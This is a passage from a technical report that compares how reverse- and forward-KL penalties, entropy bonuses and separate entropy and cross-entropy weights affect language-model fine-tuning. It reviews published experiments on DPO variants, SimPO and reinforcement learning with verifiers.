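So whenever the policy has less entropy than the reference, the forward-KL step raises the policy's entropy. The reverse KL does not guarantee this. In the twelve-token counterexample, where the policy almost never produces ten tokens that hold 65% of the reference's probability, the reverse KL lowers entropy at a rate of 0.124. Under the forward KL, the policy's average surprisal is 7.68 nats on the reference's tokens and 0.67 on its own, so entropy rises at a rate of 7.01. That rate holds only for very small steps, but moving a tenth of the way along the straight line still raises entropy from 0.67 to 1.02 nats.

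Ordinary gradient steps behave differently. They change each logit by ηβ[π_ref(a) − π(a)], and the entropy changes by

ΔH ≈ −ηβ Σ π(a) [log π(a) + H(π)] [π_ref(a) − π(a)]

The table compares the two divergences for the policies from the section on single steps, per unit of ηβ.

| Policy | Reverse KL, natural | Forward KL, natural | Reverse KL, plain | Forward KL, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharper, three tokens | +0.333 | +0.595 | +0.045 | +0.075 |
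| Flatter, three tokens | −0.101 | −0.091 | −0.032 | −0.030 |
| Twelve tokens, rare ones at 0.00001 | −0.124 | +7.008 | −0.065 | −0.004 |
| Twelve tokens, rare ones at 0.001 | +0.195 | +3.948 | −0.067 | +0.019 |

Under a plain gradient, even the forward KL slightly lowers entropy in the counterexample. The large natural-gradient figure also depends on tokens that the policy almost never draws. One of the ten rare tokens appears about once in 10,000 positions, and its gradient is then multiplied by −6,499, compared with −8.8 if k1 were in the reward. In a batch without rare tokens, the two common tokens push entropy down.

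Where training ends also depends on the divergence. Tang and Munos give the policy that maximises the reward minus β times the forward KL:

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The next table compares it with the reverse-KL optimum when "a" earns a reward of 1.

| β | Penalty | "the" | "a" | "her" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reverse KL | 0.521 | 0.405 | 0.074 | 0.899 |
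| 1 | Forward KL | 0.484 | 0.447 | 0.069 | 0.896 |
| 0.1 | Reverse KL | 0.0002 | 0.9998 | 0.00002 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | Forward KL | 0.069 | 0.922 | 0.010 | 0.304 |

With a strong penalty, the two versions hardly differ. With a weak one, the version without an entropy bonus leaves far more entropy. It keeps each unrewarded token at roughly β times its reference probability, because dropping any token the reference uses would make the forward KL infinite. Under the reverse KL, an unrewarded token's probability shrinks exponentially in 1/β. Removing the entropy bonus therefore need not reduce entropy, at least for a single decision and a training run that reaches the optimum.

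### Later tokens

Most code computes a KL loss at each token and adds up the results. The gradient for a whole response contains more than this. Tang and Munos split it into

E[ Σₜ ℓₜ ∇log π(yₜ) ] + E[ Σₜ (Σ₍s>t₎ ℓₛ) ∇log π(yₜ) ]

where ℓₜ is the log-ratio at position t, and both gradients are conditional on the text so far. The first sum is what a per-token k2 loss produces. The second accounts for the way a token changes the positions that follow and so the entropy and cross-entropy there. A per-token loss omits it. When k1 enters the reward, by contrast, each token receives credit for the penalties that come after it, provided that the trainer adds up rewards to the end of the response.

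In the earlier example in which choosing "her" leads to a position where the two models differ by 2 nats, a per-token k2 loss gives an entropy gain of 0.333β at the first token instead of 0.191β.

If the policy matches the reference at every later position, the omitted terms cancel only when α and β are equal. Suppose again that "the" leads to ten equally likely endings. They add 2.303 nats of entropy and, if the policy copies the reference, the same amount of cross-entropy. With α = 0.02 and β = 0.01, the full objective includes an extra 0.023 of credit to "the" for what follows, which a per-token loss omits.

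Liu and colleagues prove that k1 in the reward is equivalent to k2 as a loss, but the equivalence has the same limit. They treat the whole response as one action, so the loss squares the sum of the log-ratios. Squaring each token's log-ratio and then summing gives only the first part of the gradient. The per-token k3 loss sums forward-KL gradients at positions the policy reached, whereas the forward KL of a whole response averages over positions the reference reaches. Tang and Munos note that the result is not even a partial gradient of any divergence between whole responses.

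### Stale samples and clipping

Trainers often make several updates on one batch, or generate text on separate machines with a slightly outdated copy of the policy. The samples then come from an older policy, π_old, and the average of ∇log π over them is no longer zero.

This makes k1 harmful as a loss, rather than merely ineffective. Its average gradient becomes Σ π_old(a) ∇log π(a), and minimising the loss changes each logit in proportion to π(a) − π_old(a). The update therefore pushes each token's logit further in the direction its probability has moved since sampling, so if training is sharpening the policy, this term sharpens it further.

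The gradients of k2 and k3 are still zero when the policy equals the reference, because the coefficient on each token's gradient is then zero. Away from that point, the old policy determines each token's weight, so neither gradient is exactly that of the KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) finds that the bias is generally smaller for k2, and it uses the gradient of k2 while reporting the value of k3. A biased gradient does not always change the optimum. Tang and Munos cite results in which a squared log-ratio over the whole response preserves the original optimum even on samples from another policy.

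The usual correction multiplies each sample by the ratio π/π_old. If the trainer multiplies k3 by this ratio and lets the software differentiate through the ratio too, the number multiplying ∇log π becomes, apart from the ratio itself,

k3 + (1 − π_ref/π) = ℓ

This is the reverse-KL gradient, which restores the entropy bonus. The correction works even with fresh samples, where the ratio equals 1, because the ratio's derivative is not zero. Zhang et al. explain this by showing that k3 averages to an "unnormalised" KL, which also counts any difference in total probability. That difference is zero for two distributions that each sum to one. The correction covers only single tokens. For a whole response, the ratio is a product over all tokens and can vary greatly. *What Broke & Why* recommends putting the KL in the reward until libraries adopt the corrected k3.

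PPO's clipping affects a penalty in the reward differently from a penalty in a separate loss. Clipping drops the gradient of a token whose probability has already moved too far in the direction its score pushes it. Suppose a token has an advantage of 1 and a log-ratio of 2, with β = 0.1. With k1 in the reward, its combined score is 0.8. If its probability has already grown by 30% and the limit is 20%, clipping removes the whole gradient, including the penalty's share, which would have restored some entropy. A separate loss still acts on the token, with a strength of 0.2 for k2 and 0.086 for k3.

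Liu and colleagues propose clipping a separate KL term as well, but their formula subtracts the smaller of the clipped and unclipped penalties when it should subtract the larger. As a result, for a token that the policy overuses, the penalty stops acting once the token's probability has grown past the limit. Their version with the penalty inside the reward does not have this problem.

### Tests of the estimators

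Experiments agree most clearly on k1 as a loss. Tang and Munos tried it on a problem with 100 possible actions and no reward, and the KL drifted upward instead of falling. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on about 7,300 mathematics prompts, using fresh samples, eight responses per prompt and β = 0.5. The smaller model's training curves with k1 as a loss were almost indistinguishable from those without a penalty, and its average score on mathematics benchmarks was 30.9 with the loss and 31.3 without it. The larger model scored 41.8 with the loss and 41.4 without it, though its policy suddenly moved further from the reference late in training.

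In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with five fresh responses per prompt and β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. With k1 as a loss, Llama became unstable at every value except 0.1. With k3 in the reward, both models partly or completely collapsed at every value. Shah and colleagues attribute that collapse to bias and high variance. The sign of the gradient is a more direct explanation, because this penalty rewards the policy for abandoning tokens.

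In practice, the most important comparison is between k3 as a loss and a true reverse-KL gradient. Tang and Munos found no clear difference when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001, as both versions reached about the same reward at a given KL. They suggest that the policy stayed so close to the reference that the two divergences were nearly equal. They then removed the reward and trained the same model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL, which starts far from zero. The per-token reverse-KL gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while k3 made little progress. Including each token's effect on later tokens sped up learning further.

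Shah and colleagues do report a difference in reinforcement learning. After 250 steps at β = 0.05, Qwen with k1 in the reward scored a relative 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions than with k3 as a loss. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Their test changes two things at once, because k1 in the reward also accounts for later tokens. In a shorter run, using k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient, also outperformed using k3 as a loss alone. That supports the gradient as the cause but does not isolate the entropy bonus from the rest of the gradient.

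Liu and colleagues got the opposite ranking on benchmarks, by a small margin. With k2 as a loss, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 29.6 on mathematics and the smaller model 24.0. With k3, they averaged 31.4 and 24.1. Both versions scored far below the runs without a penalty. At β = 0.5 the penalty prevented much of the learning, so k3, the looser one, had an advantage that might disappear at the small coefficients people normally use. For example, the open-source training library Open-instruct applies a fixed β of 0.05 in the loss, according to RLHF Book.

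Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on an arithmetic puzzle using stale samples, with three levels of delay between sampling and updating. At β = 0.005, training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 as a loss. It was unstable with k1 as a loss, with k3 in the reward, and with no penalty. Since k3 as a loss has no entropy bonus, these runs could be stabilised without one.

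Measurements of entropy conflict. In the runs by Liu and colleagues, k2 as a loss kept entropy slightly higher than k3 did. Shah and colleagues measured checkpoints of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and biology questions. Entropy was lower with k1 in the reward than with k3 as a loss, although k1 in the reward is the version with the entropy bonus. The forward KL was lower with k3, as expected from its gradient.

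The results could conflict because the penalties differed in effective strength. In the runs by Liu and colleagues, k2 held the policy closer to the reference, and since entropy fell without a penalty, staying closer would also have kept entropy higher. The result from Shah and colleagues matches the weak-penalty rows of the table of optima, where the forward KL preserves more entropy. Neither group compared the versions at equal distance from the reference, so the entropy differences could reflect how strongly each penalty acted as well as which terms it contained.

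## Experiments that weight the two terms separately

DPO computes its loss from the log-probabilities of two stored responses, so it avoids the problems of estimating a KL from samples. Changing one coefficient in that loss gives the entropy and cross-entropy terms separate weights. Two groups tried this on closely related versions of the open model Mistral-7B and made opposite recommendations. Ordinary DPO has a ratio α/β of 1. Omura and colleagues mostly favour values slightly below 1, while Slocum and colleagues favour values above 1.

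### Lowering the entropy weight

Omura and colleagues tested their method, H-DPO, with the published recipe for the chat model Zephyr-7B. They started with a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on dialogues, then trained it on UltraFeedback, a large collection of preference pairs. They held β at 0.01, varied the ratio from 0.8 to 1.2, and repeated the training with three random seeds.

To measure entropy, they generated 25 responses to each of 200 test prompts at temperature 1 and averaged the negative log-probability per token. They also computed Self-BLEU, which measures how much the responses overlap in wording, and Distinct-2, the share of word pairs that are not repeats.

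| Ratio α/β | Entropy per token | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Distinct-2 (higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.718 | 0.252 | 0.690 |
| 1.1 | 1.483 | 0.293 | 0.652 |
| 1 (DPO) | 1.323 | 0.326 | 0.633 |
| 0.95 | 1.223 | 0.339 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 1.113 | 0.364 | 0.590 |
| 0.8 | 0.977 | 0.391 | 0.574 |

Each change in the ratio moved all three measures in the predicted direction. An entropy of 1.323 nats corresponds to an even choice among 3.8 tokens at each position. The equivalent number of tokens is 2.7 at a ratio of 0.8 and 5.6 at a ratio of 1.2.

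For a small change in the ratio, the formula for the optimum also predicts the size of the effect, which is the change in the ratio times the variance of log π(y) across responses. Raising the ratio from 1 to 1.1 added 0.160 nats per token, or 48 nats over a response of 300 tokens. To match the formula, the log-probabilities of such responses would need a standard deviation of about 22 nats. That is plausible, but nobody measured it, so the table confirms only the direction of the effect.

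The accuracy results are less clear. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, HumanEval contains short programming tasks, MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. The scores are percentages with standard errors.

| Ratio α/β | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 26.4 ± 1.8 | 28.8 ± 0.5 | 31.8 ± 0.2 | 59.6 ± 0.7 |
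| 0.95 | 27.8 ± 1.4 | 30.7 ± 0.4 | 32.4 ± 0.03 | 60.2 ± 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 28.8 ± 2.3 | 29.6 ± 0.5 | 32.3 ± 0.2 | 60.9 ± 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 28.7 ± 1.2 | 27.8 ± 0.7 | 31.9 ± 0.2 | 59.9 ± 0.6 |

The gain on GSM8K at a ratio of 0.9 is 2.4 points, which is less than the standard error of the difference (about 2.9). The gains on HumanEval and MMLU-Pro at 0.95 are about three standard errors, although three seeds give only a rough estimate of the error. At 0.8 most of the advantage is gone, and the HumanEval score is below DPO's.

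These scores come from sampling at temperatures of 0 or 0.1, so they barely measure the benefit of a sharper distribution. If training had only sharpened each next-token distribution, the most likely token would have stayed the same and the scores would hardly have changed. Training must also have changed which tokens ranked first. Sharpening the distribution over whole responses can change that ranking, but so can other differences between the runs.

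A further experiment tested whether lowering β in plain DPO would work as well as H-DPO. Plain DPO with β = 0.009 has the same entropy weight as H-DPO with a ratio of 0.9 and β = 0.01, so the two differ only in the cross-entropy weight. H-DPO scored higher on all four tasks, for example 29.6 against 26.4 on HumanEval. However, reducing β by a tenth in plain DPO lowered its HumanEval score by 2.4 points, more than the best H-DPO setting gained. Such a large drop seems more likely to come from variation between training runs that three seeds didn't capture than from the small change in β, which suggests that the error bars are too small.

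Omura and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model, on a different preference dataset. At a ratio of 0.9, IFEval rose from 22.6 to 23.7, GSM8K fell from 5.0 to 4.4, and HumanEval fell from 2.7 to 0.6. The GSM8K and HumanEval changes mean little because the model was so weak at mathematics and programming.

The remaining tests measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. On GSM8K, lower ratios generally beat DPO. DPO did best at a temperature of 0.5 for most values of k, while the model trained at a ratio of 0.8 did best at a temperature of 1 when k was large. On HumanEval, the low ratios and DPO were nearly equal at large k, and a ratio of 1.1 did better than both beyond 100 samples.

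Omura and colleagues derive a tuning rule from this. A developer trains with ordinary DPO, then varies the sampling temperature. If performance improves below a temperature of 1, the next run should use a ratio of about 0.9 or 0.95. If performance gets worse, a ratio of about 1.1 is a better choice.

### Raising the entropy weight

Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning on conversation, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with β = 0.1 throughout. For conversation, they trained an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B for 5,000 steps on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences about chatbot replies. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They tried ratios of 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 2, 4 and 11.

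They compared these models with ordinary DPO sampled at temperatures from 1 to 1.5. They measured quality by the win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard (500 mostly technical queries), the score from a separate reward model, and the cross-entropy to the reference. They measured diversity by the distance between embeddings of the responses and by a language model's ratings of how much the responses disagreed and how varied their content was. Raising the ratio gave a better trade-off than raising the temperature for all nine pairs of quality and diversity measures. It also beat methods that discard unlikely tokens before sampling, but for only six of the nine pairs.

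Some of this advantage follows from the formula. The optimum with separate weights has the highest entropy of any policy with the same value of E[r] − βH(π, π_ref), and two of the three quality measures are the reward and the cross-entropy. Arena-Hard is a more independent test because its queries and judge were not used in training.

When asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative, the DPO model often repeated the same doctor's name, gender and family relationship. A temperature of 1.4 added variety but also produced many strings that were not words. A ratio of 2 added similar variety with much less garbled text. On 60 statements from a political questionnaire, the two settings produced similar spreads of opinion, both wider than DPO's. This doesn't test the claim about proportional representation, which would require comparing the model's answers with a measured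 split of human opinion.

For mathematics, Slocum and colleagues followed almost the same recipe as the H-DPO experiments. They took a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on the same dialogues and trained it on UltraFeedback, but raised β from 0.01 to 0.1, which they found substantially improved problem solving. They drew 128 samples for each of 200 problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a harder set. They called a GSM8K problem easy if an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B solved it within 4 samples, medium if it took 5 to 64, and hard if it took more. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

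| Problems | Samples | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K easy | 1 | 34.2 | 26.4 | 24.3 | 21.9 |
| GSM8K easy | 128 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 |
| GSM8K medium | 1 | 9.0 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| GSM8K medium | 128 | 85.3 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| GSM8K hard | 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K hard | 128 | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
| MATH hard | 128 | 28.0 | 30.6 | 29.2 | 31.9 |

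On hard GSM8K problems with 128 samples, a ratio of 1.1 beat DPO by about 10 points and DPO at a higher temperature by about 4. It matched DPO's 128-sample result with 84 samples. On easy and medium problems, DPO was better almost everywhere, and by a wide margin when the model had only one attempt. The useful range was also narrow, since a ratio of 1.2 did worse than DPO on the hard problems.

These figures have no error bars. If the 200 problems were split evenly across the three difficulty levels, the 4-point lead over temperature scaling would be about three problems. The lead also depends on the baseline's sampling method. With min-p sampling, which drops any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning did best on hard MATH problems.

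The single-sample rows help explain the gain on hard problems. At a ratio of 1.1, the model solved hard GSM8K problems slightly less often per attempt than DPO did (1.24% against 1.43%), yet it solved more of them within 128 attempts (58% against 49%) because the extra entropy spread its successes over more problems. If every problem had DPO's average success rate, 128 attempts would solve 84% of them. DPO solved far fewer because its successes were concentrated on certain problems and it almost never solved others. The same calculation for a ratio of 1.1 gives 80%, which is closer to the 58% that the model solved.

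Slocum and colleagues explain the effect with the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance of at least one success in N attempts when each succeeds with probability p. With 128 attempts, raising p from 0.5% to 1% increases that chance from 47% to 72%, while lowering p from 30% to 20% on an easy problem barely reduces it. The formula is concave in p, so Jensen's inequality implies that, for a given average p, less variation between problems raises the expected number of problems solved. Slocum and colleagues cite the inequality for the opposite claim, that more variation can raise the total, but their results fit the corrected version.

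The last experiment measured calibration on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. The model answered with a letter, and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave its choices with how often those choices were correct. DPO made calibration worse than before preference training. Higher ratios made it better than before that training, with accuracy about the same or slightly higher. Choosing a letter is close to a single-token decision, where separate weights and an ordinary sampling temperature have nearly the same effect. The calibration results are therefore weaker evidence for separate weights than the results on longer text.

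### Why the recommendations differ

The two groups tested different ranges. Slocum and colleagues tried no ratio or sampling temperature below 1. Their results on easy and medium problems get worse as the ratio rises from 1 to 1.2, as one would expect if the best ratio for those problems were 1 or lower. The two papers agree on that point.

The number of samples accounts for more of the difference. With the three GSM8K groups weighted equally, a ratio of 1.1 is 5.6 points behind DPO at 16 samples, 0.9 behind at 64 and 1.7 ahead at 128. The real mix of easy and hard problems would move the crossover, but the equal-weight crossover is close to where Omura and colleagues saw a ratio of 1.1 overtake DPO on HumanEval.

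GSM8K still doesn't fit, because lower ratios helped there in the H-DPO experiments even at large k. The reason may be β, which was ten times smaller in those runs. The DPO model there did best at a temperature of 0.5, which suggests that its distribution at a temperature of 1 was too flat for the task. This is the opposite of what theory predicts, since a smaller β makes the optimum sharper and should leave more room for extra entropy. But with a small β, the policy also has to move much further from the reference to fit the same preferences, and it may have picked up noise in doing so. A lower entropy weight, like a lower temperature, would remove some of that noise. Testing this would require running the same range of ratios at both values of β, which neither group tried.

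Omura and colleagues argue that the task matters, because a mathematics problem has one correct answer and rewards precision, while a programming task has many valid solutions. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) offer evidence for this from reinforcement learning with a verifier in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*. They start from an ordinary KL penalty and subtract γ log π_ref from the reward, calling this subtraction an entropy bonus. In this report's terms, it leaves the entropy weight at β and lowers the cross-entropy weight to β − γ, which makes the probabilities of equally correct answers more even. Adding γ log π_ref instead raises the cross-entropy weight and makes those probabilities less even.

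The bonus helped on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and hurt on MATH500, a set of competition problems. Adding the term had the opposite effects. Gai and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to how many distinct correct solutions their problems have on average, and found the same pattern on several other datasets.

That account fits HumanEval but not the hard GSM8K problems, which have a single final answer and still benefited from a higher ratio. Diversity can help when a problem has many correct solutions, or when the model's most likely approach is wrong and only an unusual attempt succeeds. In the second case, the benefit depends on how many attempts the model gets and on having a way to recognise a correct one.

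The choice of diversity measure made little difference in these experiments. In the H-DPO experiments, entropy and both measures of wording diversity gave the same ranking. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with entropy coefficients from −0.001 to 0.002. The variety of five-token sequences closely followed entropy over training, with an average rank correlation of 0.88.

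The two groups made different comparisons. Omura and colleagues compared models at equal accuracy on MMLU-Pro and found higher entropy at lower ratios, because those models could be sampled at higher temperatures for the same accuracy. Their claim that H-DPO gives more diversity therefore refers to a low ratio combined with a high temperature. Only one letter is correct on a multiple-choice question, so the extra entropy is variation in the reasoning and wording. Slocum and colleagues sampled their models at a temperature of 1 and judged open-ended replies. Both results can be true, and nobody has compared a low ratio at a high temperature with a high ratio at a temperature of 1 on the same task.

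### What training on fixed pairs can test

In both sets of experiments, the policy never trained on its own responses. The loss depends only on the policy's log-ratio between the two stored responses, so training can lower both probabilities by the same factor without changing the loss. The probability removed from them must go to other text, but the loss does not determine which. A rise in measured entropy shows that the weight affected the whole model, but not that the model reached the distribution in the formula.

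The ratio also changes which pairs influence training most at the start. At a ratio of 11 with β = 0.1, if the two responses differ by 10 nats under the reference, the initial gradient is about 22,000 times as large when the preferred response is the less likely one as when it is the likelier one. Roughly speaking, pairs in which people preferred the likelier response have almost no effect at first. This is another reason to doubt that 5,000 steps brought such a model near its optimum. At a ratio of 0.9 with β = 0.01, even a difference of 100 nats changes the gradient by only about 10%, so H-DPO's results are less affected.

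### Larger models and other datasets

*Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) weighted the two terms separately when training models with 4 to 106 billion parameters. The models worked as coding agents, reading a repository, running commands and editing files over many turns to fix a reported bug. Each preference pair contained one attempt that passed the project's tests and one that failed. The entropy weight was 0.11 and the cross-entropy weight was 0.10, a ratio of 1.1.

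With a 30-billion-parameter model, weighting the two terms separately beat equal weights on a single attempt, and the gap grew as the number of attempts rose to 16. In a separate analysis with a 4-billion-parameter model, attempts at the same bug were also less alike, with an average cosine similarity between the model's representations of them of 0.864, against 0.913 with equal weights. In a related version of the method that labels single attempts as good or bad, raising the sampling temperature of a 30-billion-parameter model trained with equal weights did not give the same benefit, and results declined above a temperature of 0.9.

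These agents sampled at a temperature of 0.7, where the H-DPO tuning rule would suggest a ratio below 1. Their success favours the explanation based on tasks with many valid solutions over the one based on temperature.

Variety cannot explain the gain on a single attempt, but the pair weighting may. A bug fix can run to thousands of tokens, so the log-probabilities of two attempts under the reference can easily differ by 500 nats. With a ratio of 1.1, the initial gradient is then about 150 times as large when the successful attempt is the less likely one as when it is the more likely one. Training would concentrate on successes that were unlikely under the reference, many of them long. This could improve the model without changing its entropy. The same saturation fits the report by Yu and colleagues that very large ratios make the gradients vanish.

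Pan and colleagues provide a cleaner test of the weights, although they present it as a test of their own method, QEMPO-KL, which they derive from constrained entropy maximisation. They use Soft Preference Learning as a baseline. For preference pairs, the two methods have identical losses once the multipliers are rewritten as α and β. Their trials of QEMPO-KL settings on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, therefore test different values of the two separate weights. Diversity is an average of lexical, semantic and syntactic measures, and GPT-4o scored quality on conversational questions. The first row is their baseline with an ordinary penalty.

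| α | β | Ratio | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.00 | 40.36 | 6.30 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 1.20 | 41.86 | 6.35 |
| 0.014 | 0.010 | 1.40 | 42.52 | 6.43 |
| 0.016 | 0.010 | 1.60 | 42.91 | 6.34 |
| 0.016 | 0.012 | 1.33 | 42.50 | 6.28 |
| 0.010 | 0.006 | 1.67 | 42.45 | 6.36 |

With β fixed at 0.010, each increase in α raised diversity without reducing quality. Lowering β to 0.006 with α at 0.010 also raised diversity, by about 2 points. These runs used H-DPO's value of β and its preference data, so a small β does not by itself make higher ratios of α to β harmful, at least in conversation.

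The results varied more between models. In the runs labelled Soft Preference Learning, diversity was 1.8 to 3.8 points higher than with the ordinary penalty on three of four models, with almost no loss of quality on the two Qwen models and a loss of 0.53 on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, diversity was lower than with the ordinary penalty (37.2 against 38.0) and quality was much lower (6.71 against 7.80). The cause must lie in the weights or the training run, not in the separation of the two terms, which Pan and colleagues blame because they think it removes the joint constraint that the KL provides. QEMPO-KL separates the same terms in the same loss, and on the same model it reached a diversity of 39.7 and a quality of 7.31. The paper lists weights for the other methods but not for Soft Preference Learning.

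### Separate weights in online training

When the policy trains on its own samples, extra entropy can reinforce itself. Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,000 mathematics problems, drawing ten responses to each, and found that both QEMPO-KL and a variant without a reference model could drive entropy so high that reward fell sharply. They attributed this to the objective rewarding entropy even when answers were wrong. They then applied the entropy-raising part of the loss only to data with correct answers, and training became stable. With one attempt per problem, both methods were about as accurate as an ordinary penalty. With more attempts, they were more accurate, by a larger margin on harder datasets.

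It is unclear whether the QEMPO-KL run used a fixed reference. The equation uses the reference model's log-probabilities, but the simplified code published with it uses those of the policy that generated the samples. If the experiments did the same, the reference changed with the policy and gave no lasting protection against incoherent text.

Gai and colleagues derived a similar restriction theoretically. They subtract the log-probability term from the reward of correct responses and add it for incorrect ones, so training flattens the distribution over correct solutions and sharpens it over incorrect ones. They report gains over ordinary GRPO with both single and multiple attempts, on Countdown and mathematics, of up to 6.7% on an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. Both remedies make the weights depend on whether a response is correct, which an entropy bonus and a reference penalty with fixed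 coefficients cannot do.

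## Trials that keep an entropy bonus and drop the reference

Setting the cross-entropy weight to zero leaves a reward and an entropy bonus, with no reference model. This saves the reference model's memory and computation, and it would do little harm if the KL penalty worked mainly through its entropy term. Researchers have tried it since 2019. The results were poor when the reward came from a learned model and less poor when it came from a verifier.

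### A sentiment reward without the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues wrote that their penalty "plays the role of an entropy bonus", and they tested whether such a bonus could replace it. They needed a reward they could compute exactly, so they trained a small classifier on Amazon reviews and used its log odds that a text was positive. The policy, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on books, read an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens and wrote 24 more. They trained one policy on this reward with no penalty, and another with an entropy bonus set to a target of 30 nats per continuation.

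The policy with neither term continued three unrelated excerpts with the same string in all six published samples. The string starts "! These These These sound flowed instantly". With the entropy bonus, the continuations differed but recombined a few fragments, such as "prisingly", "Liam" and "Love this ride instantly tightly". Both policies reached an average score of about +8, at which the classifier gives a text a 99.97% probability of being positive.

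The entropy bonus did add variety. A target of 30 nats over 24 tokens is 1.25 nats per token, the same as an even choice among about 3.5 tokens. Ordinary prose can be at least that varied, so sensible text could have met the target too. But entropy depends only on how widely the policy spreads its probability, so swapping every sensible string for a nonsensical one would leave it unchanged.

Under the full penalty, a sampled token's share of the reward is β(log π_ref − log π), which is zero for every token at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference. With an entropy bonus alone, the share is −α log π, so a token with a probability of 0.9 receives 0.1α, while a one-in-a-million token receives 13.8α. From the first update, the bonus gives more reward to tokens to which the reference assigns low probability, and only the cross-entropy term could cancel that difference in reward.

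*SAGE* (2026) points out that an entropy bonus does not steer the policy toward any particular response. The reward and the reference do, so dropping the reference leaves only the reward to steer it.

The size of the vocabulary makes this a serious problem. Suppose one token is right and has a reward of 1, while 50,000 others are wrong and have a reward of 0. With an entropy bonus alone, the optimal policy makes the total probability of the wrong tokens 50,000 × e^(−1/α) times that of the right one. The table compares this with a full KL penalty, with α = β, toward a reference that gives the wrong tokens a total probability of 0.1%.

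| Coefficient | Probability of a wrong token, entropy bonus only | Probability of a wrong token, full penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01% | below 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | 69% | below 0.0001% |
| 0.2 | 99.7% | 0.0007% |
| 1 | 99.99% | 0.04% |

With only the entropy bonus, a fourfold increase in its coefficient α takes the policy from almost always choosing the right token to almost always choosing a wrong one. Including the reference keeps the wrong tokens' combined probability from rising above its initial 0.1%. With the bonus alone, right and wrong are equally likely when α equals the difference in reward divided by log 50,000, which is about 0.092 here. If choosing the right token raises the expected reward by only 0.01, this value of α falls to about 0.0009.

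In the sentiment experiment, the reward did not favour sensible text, since gibberish scored +8. A cross-entropy term toward a reference model would have penalised the gibberish heavily. If its average surprise under the reference were 8 nats per token, the cross-entropy would be 192 nats, and 30 nats of entropy would offset less than a sixth of that. At β = 0.1, the remaining penalty would be about 16, twice the score.

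### SimPO as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

A method without a reference model can still work well on stored preference pairs. Meng, Xia and Chen introduced SimPO, short for simple preference optimisation, in 2024. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token under the policy, and its loss is

−log σ( (α/|y_w|) log π(y_w) − (α/|y_l|) log π(y_l) − m )

where |y| is the length of a response in tokens and m is a fixed margin by which the preferred response should win.

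Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive this loss from an objective with a reward and an entropy bonus. With β set to zero, the two-weight preference loss becomes

−log σ( α log π(y_w) − α log π(y_l) )

To get SimPO, they replace α with α/|y| and add the margin.

The replacement is not strictly valid. The entropy weight multiplies an average over all responses, so it can't depend on the length of one of them, and if the two responses had different weights, the normalising constant would no longer cancel between them. Moving the length inside the average repairs the argument. The objective becomes

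E[ r(y) − (α/|y|) log π(y) ]

and its optimum gives the SimPO loss with one extra term inside σ, α(1/|y_w| − 1/|y_l|). For responses of 100 and 200 tokens, that term is only 0.005α in size. SimPO is therefore very nearly the preference-pair version of an entropy bonus without a reference, apart from the margin, which the objective does not explain.

### The same objective with fresh samples

If SimPO works, an entropy bonus might also replace the KL penalty when the policy trains on its own samples. Çağatan and Akgün tested this by training two open Pythia models, with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts. They used RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt. The reward was a learned reward model's score minus either β times the log-ratio, as usual, or (α/|y|) log π. GPT-4o-mini then compared the models' summaries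 with reference summaries.

With the 1-billion-parameter model and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which suits KL-penalised training, every entropy coefficient led to overoptimisation, in which the policy exploited the reward model while its summaries got worse. Results were much better at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷. Runs whose KL stayed well behaved won about 50–55% of comparisons, against 30–35% for the model before reinforcement learning. But a run with an entropy coefficient of zero also won about 50%, so the smaller learning rate explains the improvement better than the bonus does.

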